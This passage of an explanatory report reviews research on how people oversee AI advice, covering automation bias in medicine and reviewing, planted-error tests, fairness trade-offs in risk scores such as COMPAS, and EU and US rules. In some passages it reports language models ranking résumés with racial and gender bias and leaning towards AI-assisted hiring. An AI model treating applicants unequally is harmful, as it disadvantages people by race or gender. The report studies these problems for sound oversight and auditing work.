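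Those figures compare wrong advice with right advice, so part of each fall comes from losing the help of right advice. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021) has a cleaner baseline, because general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing a fictitious AI's answer. When the answer was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and the practitioners' confidence rose by 5.7 points. When it was right, the share of correct diagnoses rose by 13 to 17 points.

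A language model can give a full argument for a wrong diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

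The scores are averages over all six cases. If the faulty advice harmed only the three cases that contained it, scores on those three were about 28 points lower on average. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped, but it did not fully protect the physicians from faulty advice.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors would notice from experience that an AI system was wrong. They ran two experiments, with 105 and 118 doctors. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, decided whether to give each one a new drug, and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive, but the two groups actually responded identically.

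In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Doctors treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100, at 70 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Doctors still treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 68 and 47, when the correct rating was 0.

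The doctors' choices made the first error hard to see. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and about 14 of the others would recover. The difference arises only because doctors gave the drug to more of the first group. A doctor who just counted recoveries would conclude that the AI was right. To test it fairly, the doctor would have to compare treated patients in the two groups, and then untreated patients, but a typical doctor left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated. The same problem arises whenever staff act on a risk score and later judge it by the outcomes.

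Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the AI was not entirely unreasonable. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the system was validated or experimental. Every doctor saw labels from an AI, so the experiments cannot show whether doctors would have questioned a colleague's classification any sooner.

### Good advice that people waste

An experiment that gives people only wrong advice can show whether they trust it too much, but not whether they trust good advice too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) instead used real predictions from an AI model that estimates the probability of various conditions from a chest X-ray. They had 227 radiologists read X-rays with and without these predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, and compared the results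 with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The model outperformed 78% of the radiologists, with an AUROC of 0.85. Statistically combining its predictions with the radiologists' own readings raised the AUROC to 0.88, so both contained useful information. Yet radiologists who saw the predictions were no more accurate on average than those who did not, even though their estimates moved about 18% closer to the model's. The predictions improved accuracy when the model gave a condition a low probability and reduced it when the probability was intermediate. They also helped radiologists who would have been unsure on their own, but made those who would have confidently ruled the condition out less accurate.

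Extra information should never make a perfectly rational reader worse off on average, because such a reader gives it only the weight it deserves. To find out what the radiologists were doing instead, the researchers fitted a model of how people revise their beliefs:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × log of the AI's evidence + d × log odds before

The AI's evidence is the probability of its prediction if the condition is present, divided by the probability of that prediction if the condition is absent. An ideal reader sets the weight on the AI's evidence (b) and the weight on their own judgement (d) to 1, and counts only the AI evidence that their own reading has not already supplied. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement (b was smaller than d), and they treated its evidence as independent of theirs, although both came from the same X-ray.

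Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and the AI's prediction is four times as likely if the patient has pneumonia as if they don't. If the AI has detected something the radiologist missed, the odds should rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. If it has only reacted to a shadow the radiologist already noticed, the estimate should stay at 50%. A radiologist who ignores this overlap and gives the AI, for illustration, half weight would multiply the odds by the square root of 4, which is 2, and arrive at 67% in both cases. The same habit can therefore lead to under-reliance in the first case, where 67% is too low, and over-reliance in the second, where it is too high.

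In an online experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026) found a different cause of under-reliance. Participants judged whether statements were true with the help of GPT-4o's estimates. They gave those estimates about the right weight but were overconfident in their own judgement. They would have been right more often if they had followed the AI whenever it was confident.

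### Checking other people's work with AI

Reviewers increasingly have their own AI assistants, which do not always help them. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to check a published social science study. The teams reran the study's code to see whether they got the same results, then looked for mistakes in the code and data. Some teams could not use AI, some could use ChatGPT freely, and some had to do everything through ChatGPT without reading the article, data or code themselves. The paper counted an error as major if it could affect the published study's conclusions.

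| Team | Reproduced the results | Major errors found, on average | Minor errors found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| People assisted by ChatGPT | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| Led by ChatGPT | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

The assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as the teams without AI. The differences in minor errors were not significant. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that teams with ChatGPT may have shifted some of the responsibility to it, while researchers working without AI may have tried harder to prove their worth. The experiment used the ChatGPT of 2024, so the bottom row is weak evidence of what current models could do alone. The middle row is harder to dismiss, because a better assistant would find more errors itself but would also give its users more reason to stop looking.

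### Why reviewers miss errors

These experiments contained far more errors than most reviewers meet at work. All of the proposed marks in the Greek experiment were wrong, as were half of the recommendations that one group of physicians in Pakistan could see. By contrast, the check on the summarising tool leaves 8,860 summaries unflagged, of which only 40 are bad, so a reviewer who approved them all unread would be right 99.5% of the time. Reviewers who see so few errors have little reason to keep reading closely and few chances to learn what the tool's errors look like, so success rates from experiments may well be too optimistic for routine work.

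Time also limits how much a reviewer can check. At ten minutes a summary, a reviewer can compare about 45 summaries with their documents in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. If the operator expects 90, the reviewer has to skip part of the comparison, probably whatever takes longest to look up. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify, so the hardest claims to check may get the least scrutiny.

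Many researchers also blame fluent writing for missed errors. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (2026) warns that users may accept text because it is coherent and seems credible, particularly if they lack the expertise or time to check it. This explanation is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it found had tested it directly. The trial in Pakistan did not test it either, because both groups received fluent advice. A direct test would present the same error in polished and in clumsy prose.

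Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to catch errors. *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from the World Economic Forum, argues that people keep their expertise by practising, and that AI systems take over that practice. It gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and gradually gets worse at noticing a missing clause. The article offers no measurements of this loss. In the mammogram experiment, however, very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, so losing expertise could mean missing more errors. A trainee who has only ever corrected an AI's drafts might never gain that expertise. The article recommends regular practice without the system, as pilots practise flying without autopilot.

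### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If people tend to stick with the first answer they see, it might help to have them write down their own before seeing the AI's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 70 US clinicians and a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's diagnosis before giving their own. The other group gave theirs first, then saw the AI's and could change their answers. In both groups, the system also listed where the two diagnoses agreed and disagreed, and criticised each one.

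Clinicians scored higher with the AI, whether they or the AI judged the case first. They scored 75% with ordinary reference sources, 82% when they judged first and 85% when the AI did. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant, and the trial was too small to detect a difference much below 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's answer first did significantly better. The overall results were clearly better than in an earlier trial with the same cases, where access to an unmodified model did not significantly raise physicians' scores. The clinicians in the new trial still did no better than the AI working alone.

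The trial doesn't show whether judging first protects people from bad advice, because the researchers planted no errors in the AI's answers and the AI was usually right. When advice is good, people who are slower to accept it will score lower. Among clinicians who judged first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they saw the AI's answer and fell in 8%.

The order also affected the AI. In a sample of 58 cases examined by Everett and colleagues, the AI's answer contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when the AI went first, and in 48% when it went second and could see those diagnoses. Its second opinion was then no longer independent, so an operator who wants two separate judgements has to keep the reviewer and the AI from seeing each other's answers until both have finished.

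### Explanations, warnings and training

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce reviewers' automation bias and can increase their trust in wrong recommendations. One likely reason is that a language model can write a convincing argument for a wrong answer as well as a right one, so reviewers may see no flaw in the reasoning that would expose the error. An exact reference to the source passage for a claim is more useful because the reviewer can look it up, though it will not reveal what a summary left out.

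There is better evidence for warning reviewers about particular cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and a score and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three language models from different families. Physicians with these aids scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

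The design doesn't show which aid caused the difference. The light also depends on other models detecting the error. They may detect a mistake that researchers inserted more easily than one that language models tend to share, and a green light on a shared mistake could make a reviewer more likely to accept it.

The evidence on whether training helps is mixed. The physicians in Pakistan were misled despite 20 hours of training. In DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026), Viñas said that training in critical thinking has reduced the tendency to see causes where there are none, which is one of the errors the doctors made. Megalokonomou and her colleagues are developing a course that shows teachers how and when their judgement is likely to fail, because they think just telling people that AI can be wrong isn't enough.

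### Planted errors

In most of these experiments, researchers tested reviewers by planting wrong answers, and an operator can do the same. If the operator added 200 bad summaries to the 8,860 that the check did not flag, reviewers who read them all would see an error in about one of every 38 summaries instead of one in 220. Reading the planted summaries would take about 33 extra hours a month, at ten minutes each, but each reviewer would learn which planted errors they had missed.

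The planted errors have to resemble the tool's real ones. A reviewer who spots every absurd date may still miss a wrong dose, and the test would then overstate their reliability. The operator also has to remove every planted summary before anyone can act on it. It is unclear how much of the extra alertness would last once reviewers got used to the tests, so the operator should compare how often they correct real errors before and after the change.

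### Sending only some cases to people

If people use AI advice badly, it may be better to divide the cases between people and the AI than to have both work on every case. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky worked out how to do this from a single curve, which shows how often people are right when they are shown the AI's probability x that a statement is true. If the AI's probabilities are accurate, an automatic decision will be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The operator automates the cases where this probability is above the curve and sends the rest to people.

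Suppose the AI puts a statement's chance of being true at 95%. Automatic decisions on such statements would be right 95% of the time. If people who see that estimate are right only 90% of the time, involving them adds five errors per hundred statements. At 55%, automation would be barely better than tossing a coin, and people who are right 70% of the time would add a lot. (The figures for people are invented.)

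The researchers estimated the curve in one experiment and used it to predict the accuracy of five designs in a second. All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the actual accuracy. The best design automated the cases where the AI was confident and sent the rest to people along with the AI's estimate. Hiding the estimate from them made no detectable difference, so nearly all of the benefit came from dividing the cases between the AI and people. The radiology study similarly found that for most patients the best choice was either the radiologist alone or the AI alone.

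Human review adds less accuracy when the model is better. When GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o in the researchers' calculations, the best design still sent some statements to people, but it was only negligibly more accurate than full automation. This result is for short factual statements, and it does not show that people are dispensable where they know something the AI does not, such as a patient's history.

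Having people review only the cases where the AI is unsure has a serious weakness, because nobody reviews its confident errors. Operators who use this method should still have people check a random sample of the automated cases, and all outputs of the most dangerous kinds, however confident the AI is.

### How much the layers catch together

Assume for now that reviewers correct every bad summary that the automated check flags. If they also read all the unflagged summaries and catch 60% of the 40 errors there, 16 bad summaries remain. In general:

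errors left = errors made × share the check misses × share of those that reviewers also miss

Here that is 200 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 16. The 0.4 has to be the reviewers' miss rate on the 40 errors that the check missed, which may be harder to catch than average. If reviewers tend to miss the same hard cases as the check and catch only 20% of the 40, the result is 200 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32.

| Reviewers' work | Flagged errors left | Unflagged errors left | Total |
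|---|---|---|---|
| Read only flagged summaries and correct every error | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Also read the rest and catch 60% of errors there | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Also read the rest but catch only 20% | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| As above, but correct only 90% of flagged errors | 16 | 32 | 48 |

The last row relaxes the generous assumption that reviewers catch every flagged error. Reviewers have to dismiss about six false alarms for every real error and may start dismissing flags out of habit. If they let through one flagged error in ten, the total rises by 16, and readers receive more bad summaries than if reviewers handled every flag correctly and read nothing else.

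A reviewer's overall success rate is not enough to determine which row applies. Suppose reviewers who cannot see the flags find 120 of the 200 errors, or 60%. If they find 96 of the 160 errors that the check catches and 24 of the 40 that it misses, which is 60% of each, 16 errors remain. If they instead find 112 and 8, which is 70% and 20%, 32 errors remain.

There are good reasons to expect reviewers to miss the same errors that the software misses. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists and the AI tended to lean the same way even among patients with the same true diagnosis, because they were looking at the same image. An omission that software overlooks is also easy for a person to overlook, since nothing in the summary points to it. A reviewer who can see the software's flags will also treat a missing flag as a sign that the summary is sound. Hiding the flags until the reviewer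 has decided would remove that signal, but some errors would still be hard for both to catch.

Reading the 8,860 unflagged summaries would take about 1,480 hours a month, which few operators would pay for. A random sample of 1,000 would take 167 hours to read and contain only four or five errors, too few to measure how often reviewers catch errors that the check misses. The operator can measure this with less reading by planting errors that the check has already failed to flag. If reviewers catch 24 of 40 such errors, the 95% interval for their success rate is about 43% to 75%; if they catch eight, it is about 9% to 36%.

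## Can bias be measured and corrected in use?

To find bias, operators have to choose a measure of fairness and then compare many outputs across groups of people. When the predicted outcome is more common in one group than in another, no imperfect system can satisfy all the usual measures at once. Operators may also lack data on who belongs to which group, or have too few cases to tell a real difference from chance. In experiments on hiring and lending, people who could overrule a biased AI generally failed to correct its bias, and some added their own.

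### A dispute over one risk score

COMPAS scores rate how likely criminal defendants in the United States are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, it had marked Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk mark was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of Black and white defendants marked high risk went on to reoffend.

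Both findings were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that they are linked by a formula:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p, the base rate, is the share of a group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people marked high risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of people who reoffend despite a low-risk mark, out of all who reoffend.
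- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of people with a high-risk mark among those who do not reoffend.

The formula follows from counting people. For example, two groups of 1,000 people each could have base rates of 50% and 20%, with a score that has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffend and have a high-risk mark | 400 | 160 |
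| Don't reoffend but have a high-risk mark | 100 | 40 |
| Don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

In both groups, four out of five high-risk marks are right (a PPV of 80%), and the score misses one reoffender in five. Yet people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be marked high-risk in group A as in group B. Group A has more reoffenders, so a score with the same PPV and miss rate produces more wrong marks there, and these are spread among fewer people who will not reoffend.

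In the Broward County data, the recidivism rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Because these rates differed, if COMPAS had the same positive predictive value for both groups, it could not also have had the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate for both.

### The same conflict for probabilities

Many systems give a probability instead of a high-risk or low-risk label. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions for such scores. The scores should be calibrated in each group, so that, for example, 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend. People who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who don't.

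Call the average score of reoffenders x and the average score of everyone else y. If the scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of people who reoffend, which means that in each group:

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

Rearranging gives y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p). If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side is the same too, so the base rates must be equal. The one exception is a perfect score, where x is 1 and y is 0 and the division is impossible.

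Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the result holds however the scores are produced. A panel of judges who estimated the probabilities themselves would face the same conflict, so replacing the software with people does not avoid it.

### Choosing a measure

An operator can equalize the false-positive rates, but doing so creates new errors. Lowering group A's rate to 5% while keeping the PPV at 0.8 would mean missing 80% of the group's reoffenders instead of 20%. Chouldechova estimated that for COMPAS, the same adjustment would raise the false-negative rate for Black defendants to about 70%. The operator could instead raise group B's false-positive rate to 20% by wrongly marking another 120 of its members as high risk, which would make the error rates match without helping anyone in group A.

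Accepting small differences on every measure is often more sensible. Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, show that many models can satisfy seemingly incompatible measures once the requirements are slightly looser. The formula gives an example with the Broward County base rates:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | 64% | 59% |
| False-negative rate | 45% | 40% |
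| False-positive rate | 32% | 27% |

Each measure differs by about five percentage points. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the differences on all three of their conditions can be very small only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, so this approach has limits. It may also require a different high-risk threshold for each group, which can be unlawful.

The best measure depends on what happens to people marked as high-risk. If a judge may detain them, a false positive can deprive someone of their freedom, so the false-positive rate deserves the most weight. If they are offered drug treatment, a false negative means that someone misses out on help.

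The theorem does not justify every disparity either. If group A's false-positive rate were 30% instead of 20%, with the same false-negative rate, its PPV would be 73%. Group A would then be worse off than group B on both measures, and the difference in base rates would not explain why. Improving the score also narrows the gap in false-positive rates. With a PPV of 95% and a false-negative rate of 5% for both groups, the false-positive rates would be 5% for group A and 1.25% for group B.

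The base rates may be wrong too, because courts and police record arrests or convictions, and many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cites national figures showing that US police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If half of each group reoffended, but police caught 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 40% in the other, the recorded base rates would be 40% and 20%. A score could then satisfy whichever measure the operator chose and still reproduce the difference in policing.

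### Missing traits and hidden outcomes

Comparing groups requires knowing who is in them. Many operators do not record ethnicity, disability or religion, and people may decline to disclose them. The operator can guess a person's group from a name or postcode, but wrong guesses make a disparity look smaller. Suppose a tool selects 50% of one group and 45% of another, the groups are the same size, and the guess is right for 80% of each. The measured rates will be 49% and 46%, so a five-point gap will look like a three-point gap.

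Removing a trait from the system's inputs does not guarantee equal treatment, because other inputs may reveal it. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of place of residence, which may reveal race. If the operator also deletes the trait from its own records, it can no longer check whether such a proxy is having an effect. Where the law allows, it is better to keep the trait in a separate file that the tool cannot read.

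Some outcomes never appear in the records. An employer learns how well people work only if it hires them. In a hypothetical case, 400 men and 400 women apply for jobs, the employer hires 100 of each on a tool's advice, and 80 of each do well. The PPV is 80% for both groups. But 60 of the rejected men and 150 of the rejected women would also have done well. The employer's records don't show that the tool turned away 43% of the capable men and 65% of the capable women.

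A lender could approve a few rejected applicants at random and see whether they repay, but few employers would hire people that way. Employers can instead have experienced staff reassess a sample of rejected applications without seeing the tool's answer, though the staff can only give an opinion on how those applicants would have done in the job.

### Small and overlapping groups

Selection rates are easier to measure because the operator knows whom it selected. Even so, a modest gap takes many cases to detect. For two groups of equal size, the approximate number needed in each is:

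n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none (the significance level), and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (the power). For rates of 50% and 45%, the formula gives about 1,560 people per group. If the operator has to guess group membership and the measured gap shrinks to three points, the operator needs about 4,350 per group.

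Bias is harder to measure for small groups because the operator needs more applicants in total. If a group makes up 5% of applicants, about 820 of its members are enough, since the rest provide a large comparison group, but the operator would need about 16,400 applicants to find them. For a group that makes up 1% of applicants, such as older women of one ethnicity, it would need about 78,500.

Measuring bias by race or gender alone can hide bias against groups defined by both. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) had language models rank résumés that differed in the candidate's name, as a simulation. The models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time, according to the University of Washington. An operator that compared only men with women would conclude that men had the advantage and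 miss that the models never favoured names associated with Black men over those associated with white men.

Testing every combination of characteristics can also produce false findings. Two genders, five ethnic groups, four age bands and disability status make 80 groups. If the operator tests each one at the 5% level, it should expect about four false findings even if the tool treats everyone alike. The operator can require stronger evidence from each test, but then it needs data on even more people.

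An operator that chooses which cases to check can take more of them from the smaller group. For the summarising tool, checking 150 to 200 summaries of statements given in a second language, and the same number of other summaries, would usually reveal the difference in error rates.

### Measuring bias in free text

A summary or a reference letter has no selection rate, so the operator has to decide what to compare, such as length, tone, the health problems mentioned or the use of particular words. In Rickman's test on care records, Gemma used "complex" far more often for men than for women. If each of the 272 uses had been equally likely to describe a man or a woman, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 5,000 tries. That calculation may overstate the evidence because it treats every use as independent, and a model may repeat a word within one summary. Comparing 1,000 different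 words would also produce about 50 differences at the 5% level by chance.

Rickman's method of swapping only the person's gender requires no ground truth or data about real people's traits, and an operator can create as many pairs as it likes. It also needs fewer cases, because the two candidates in each pair are otherwise identical. Suppose a hiring tool treats both candidates alike in 90% of pairs, selects only the man in 7.5% and selects only the woman in 2.5%. The gap is again five points, but about 310 pairs are enough to detect it.

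Swapping names and pronouns tests only how a system responds to those signals. It would not reveal that a tool handles statements from second-language speakers badly, or that it marks down applicants for career breaks, which women take more often than men. An operator therefore still needs to measure results for real people.

*BiasLab* (2026) uses a related method to test which side language models favour on contested workplace questions. It frames each question in two opposing ways, which helps to separate a model's own leaning from a tendency to agree with the user. The models' answers leaned consistently to one side on remote work, the length of the working week and gaps in employment, and often rejected one position more strongly than they endorsed the other. The answers uniformly favoured AI-assisted hiring, so an employer should not ask a language model whether to adopt it.

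An opinion about remote work is not bias in the sense of treating groups unequally. A negative opinion of employment gaps could become bias if the model screened applicants, but a test of opinions cannot show whether it does. The operator would have to give the model pairs of résumés with and without a gap, then check which real applicants the opinion affected.

### Résumé screening with a biased AI

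The operator of a biased system may hope that the people who make the final decisions will compensate for its bias. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 528 people in the United States, recruited online. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were similarly qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and the fifth was clearly unqualified.

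Each participant did this four times, first without an AI and then with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers took the moderate bias from tests of real language models and also reversed its direction. The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager. Since participants had to choose three people, those who avoided the unqualified candidate always chose more from one group than from the other.

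| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied moderate bias almost exactly and resisted severe bias only a little. Even those who called the recommendations poor or unimportant were influenced by them in some conditions. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

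The participants are less to blame for this result than they seem. The four main candidates were about equally good, so following the AI saved time without lowering the quality of the choice. Each participant also saw each level of bias only once. Recommending two white candidates out of four is not suspicious by itself, and nobody could have worked out from one case that the AI always made the same choice. Real recruiters see more cases, but they would still have to keep count by race to notice a moderate bias.

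Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, before seeing the résumés. Employers use similar tests in unconscious bias training. The paper reports that taking the test first could raise the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype by 13%. The evidence is weak, because none of the direct comparisons between taking the test before and after seeing the résumés was statistically significant.

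### Hiring and lending professionals

Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found a different pattern among 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair, either to hire or to lend to. The applicants were real people who had already done a sums task or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done.

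Some professionals worked without AI. Others saw grades from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans, or from a "fair" AI that ignored both traits. The researchers told those who saw AI grades which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make participants less likely to follow the generic AI than the fair one. They did not follow either closely, choosing an applicant to whom the AI gave a clearly better grade only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI.

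The AI still affected the professionals' decisions. Without an AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices to the same extent in all three conditions, so the AI's bias was added to theirs.

The fair AI was also less accurate. According to the conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the researchers first tried software that corrects for bias, but could not protect gender and nationality satisfactorily at the same time. They removed both traits instead, and accuracy fell from about 92% to 85%. The dataset was small and they had no separate test set, so the true drop in accuracy could be different.

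It is unclear why these professionals relied on the AI so much less than Wilson and colleagues' participants did. They had more relevant experience and money at stake, and their applicants differed in ways they could see. Thirteen of them, interviewed afterwards, generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

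### Selective corrections

Reviewers can also make a fair system's results unfair if they correct errors about one group more readily than errors about another. Suppose a tool underrates 100 teachers from an ethnic minority and 100 other teachers. If reviewers correct 30% of the errors in the first group and 60% in the second, 70 minority teachers and 40 others will still be underrated.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested for this habit, which they call selective adherence. In their first experiment, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. A second experiment confirmed this and also found that participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped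 minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person.

A third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place soon after a national scandal over discriminatory investigations of childcare benefits, which may have made the participants more careful. Dutch police officers were selective in a different way. In *'Just like I thought'*, they trusted and followed an AI's recommendations when these matched their own professional judgement, and explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. Such officers would probably accept a faulty recommendation that matched a prejudice, though they might reject one that surprised them.

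### Monitoring the final decisions

These experiments support Gaudeul and colleagues' advice to monitor decisions after people have intervened, as well as the AI's output. An operator needs to record what the tool recommended, what the reviewer decided and the reason for any override. If the tool recommends 50% of each group and reviewers select 50% of one and 45% of the other, testing the tool alone will not reveal the gap. If the tool recommends 50% of one group and 45% of the other, and the final rates are also 50% and 45%, the reviewers have not corrected the gap.

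The operator can then look at the overrides. Reviewers may be rejecting recommended candidates from one group for reasons they seldom apply to the other. If so, clearer criteria could help. If the tool is causing the gap, the operator can change its inputs or threshold, or stop using it for that decision, and then repeat the measurement.

Individual reviewers are much harder to judge. A recruiter who decides on 100 applicants from each of two groups in a year might select 50 from one and 45 from the other, but the margin of error on that difference is about 14 percentage points. The operator would have to combine the decisions of about 16 such recruiters to have a good chance of detecting a real five-point gap within a year, and it still would not know which recruiters were responsible.

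## What do laws and risk frameworks require when errors remain?

The main US frameworks and the European Union's AI Act mostly ask organisations to assess the remaining risk, justify accepting it and keep monitoring it. None of them sets a general limit on error rates, so an operator that has measured its tool's errors still has to decide whether the remaining ones are acceptable. The EU Act also requires human oversight of some systems, but critics argue that such rules rely on reviewers to catch errors they often miss.

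### Risk that nobody can eliminate

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework warns that trying to eliminate all risk can be counterproductive, because some failures will happen anyway and the attempt can waste scarce resources. It asks organisations to document the residual risk so that a system's buyers and users know about it. Each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate, though the framework advises halting deployment if, for example, severe harm is already occurring.

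US bank regulators had taken a similar position in April 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* states that this risk "cannot be eliminated" even by skilled modelling and robust validation. It therefore advises banks to also limit how they use a model, monitor its performance and supplement its results with other information.

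The 2011 guidance relies heavily on "effective challenge", in which informed and objective people criticise a model and have enough influence to get it changed. It relies less on the model's own users, who are less likely to question results that benefit them. For example, a loan officer paid by the number of loans approved has little reason to question scores that lead to too many approvals.

The three agencies replaced this guidance in April 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, still states that "material model risk can remain" after validation. But it sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, though they can act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It is aimed mainly at banks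 with more than $30 billion in assets.

It also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). It therefore covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not a language model that summarises loan files. Banks have to choose controls for the language model through their ordinary governance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies planned to request information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The exclusion may change less than it seems to, because the 2011 guidance covered only models with quantitative output and may already have left out tools that write prose.

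Both versions mainly address harm to the bank. When a model refuses creditworthy applicants, the bank loses some business, but the applicants may lose much more.

### What the EU Act requires

The EU AI Act focuses more directly on protecting the health, safety and fundamental rights of the people a system affects. Its main requirements apply to high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and education, and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The Act calls an organisation that uses the system a deployer.

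Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to reduce risks until it judges the residual risk acceptable, for each hazard and overall. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then control the risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The Act does not define "acceptable", and for most high-risk uses outside regulated products the provider assesses its own compliance.

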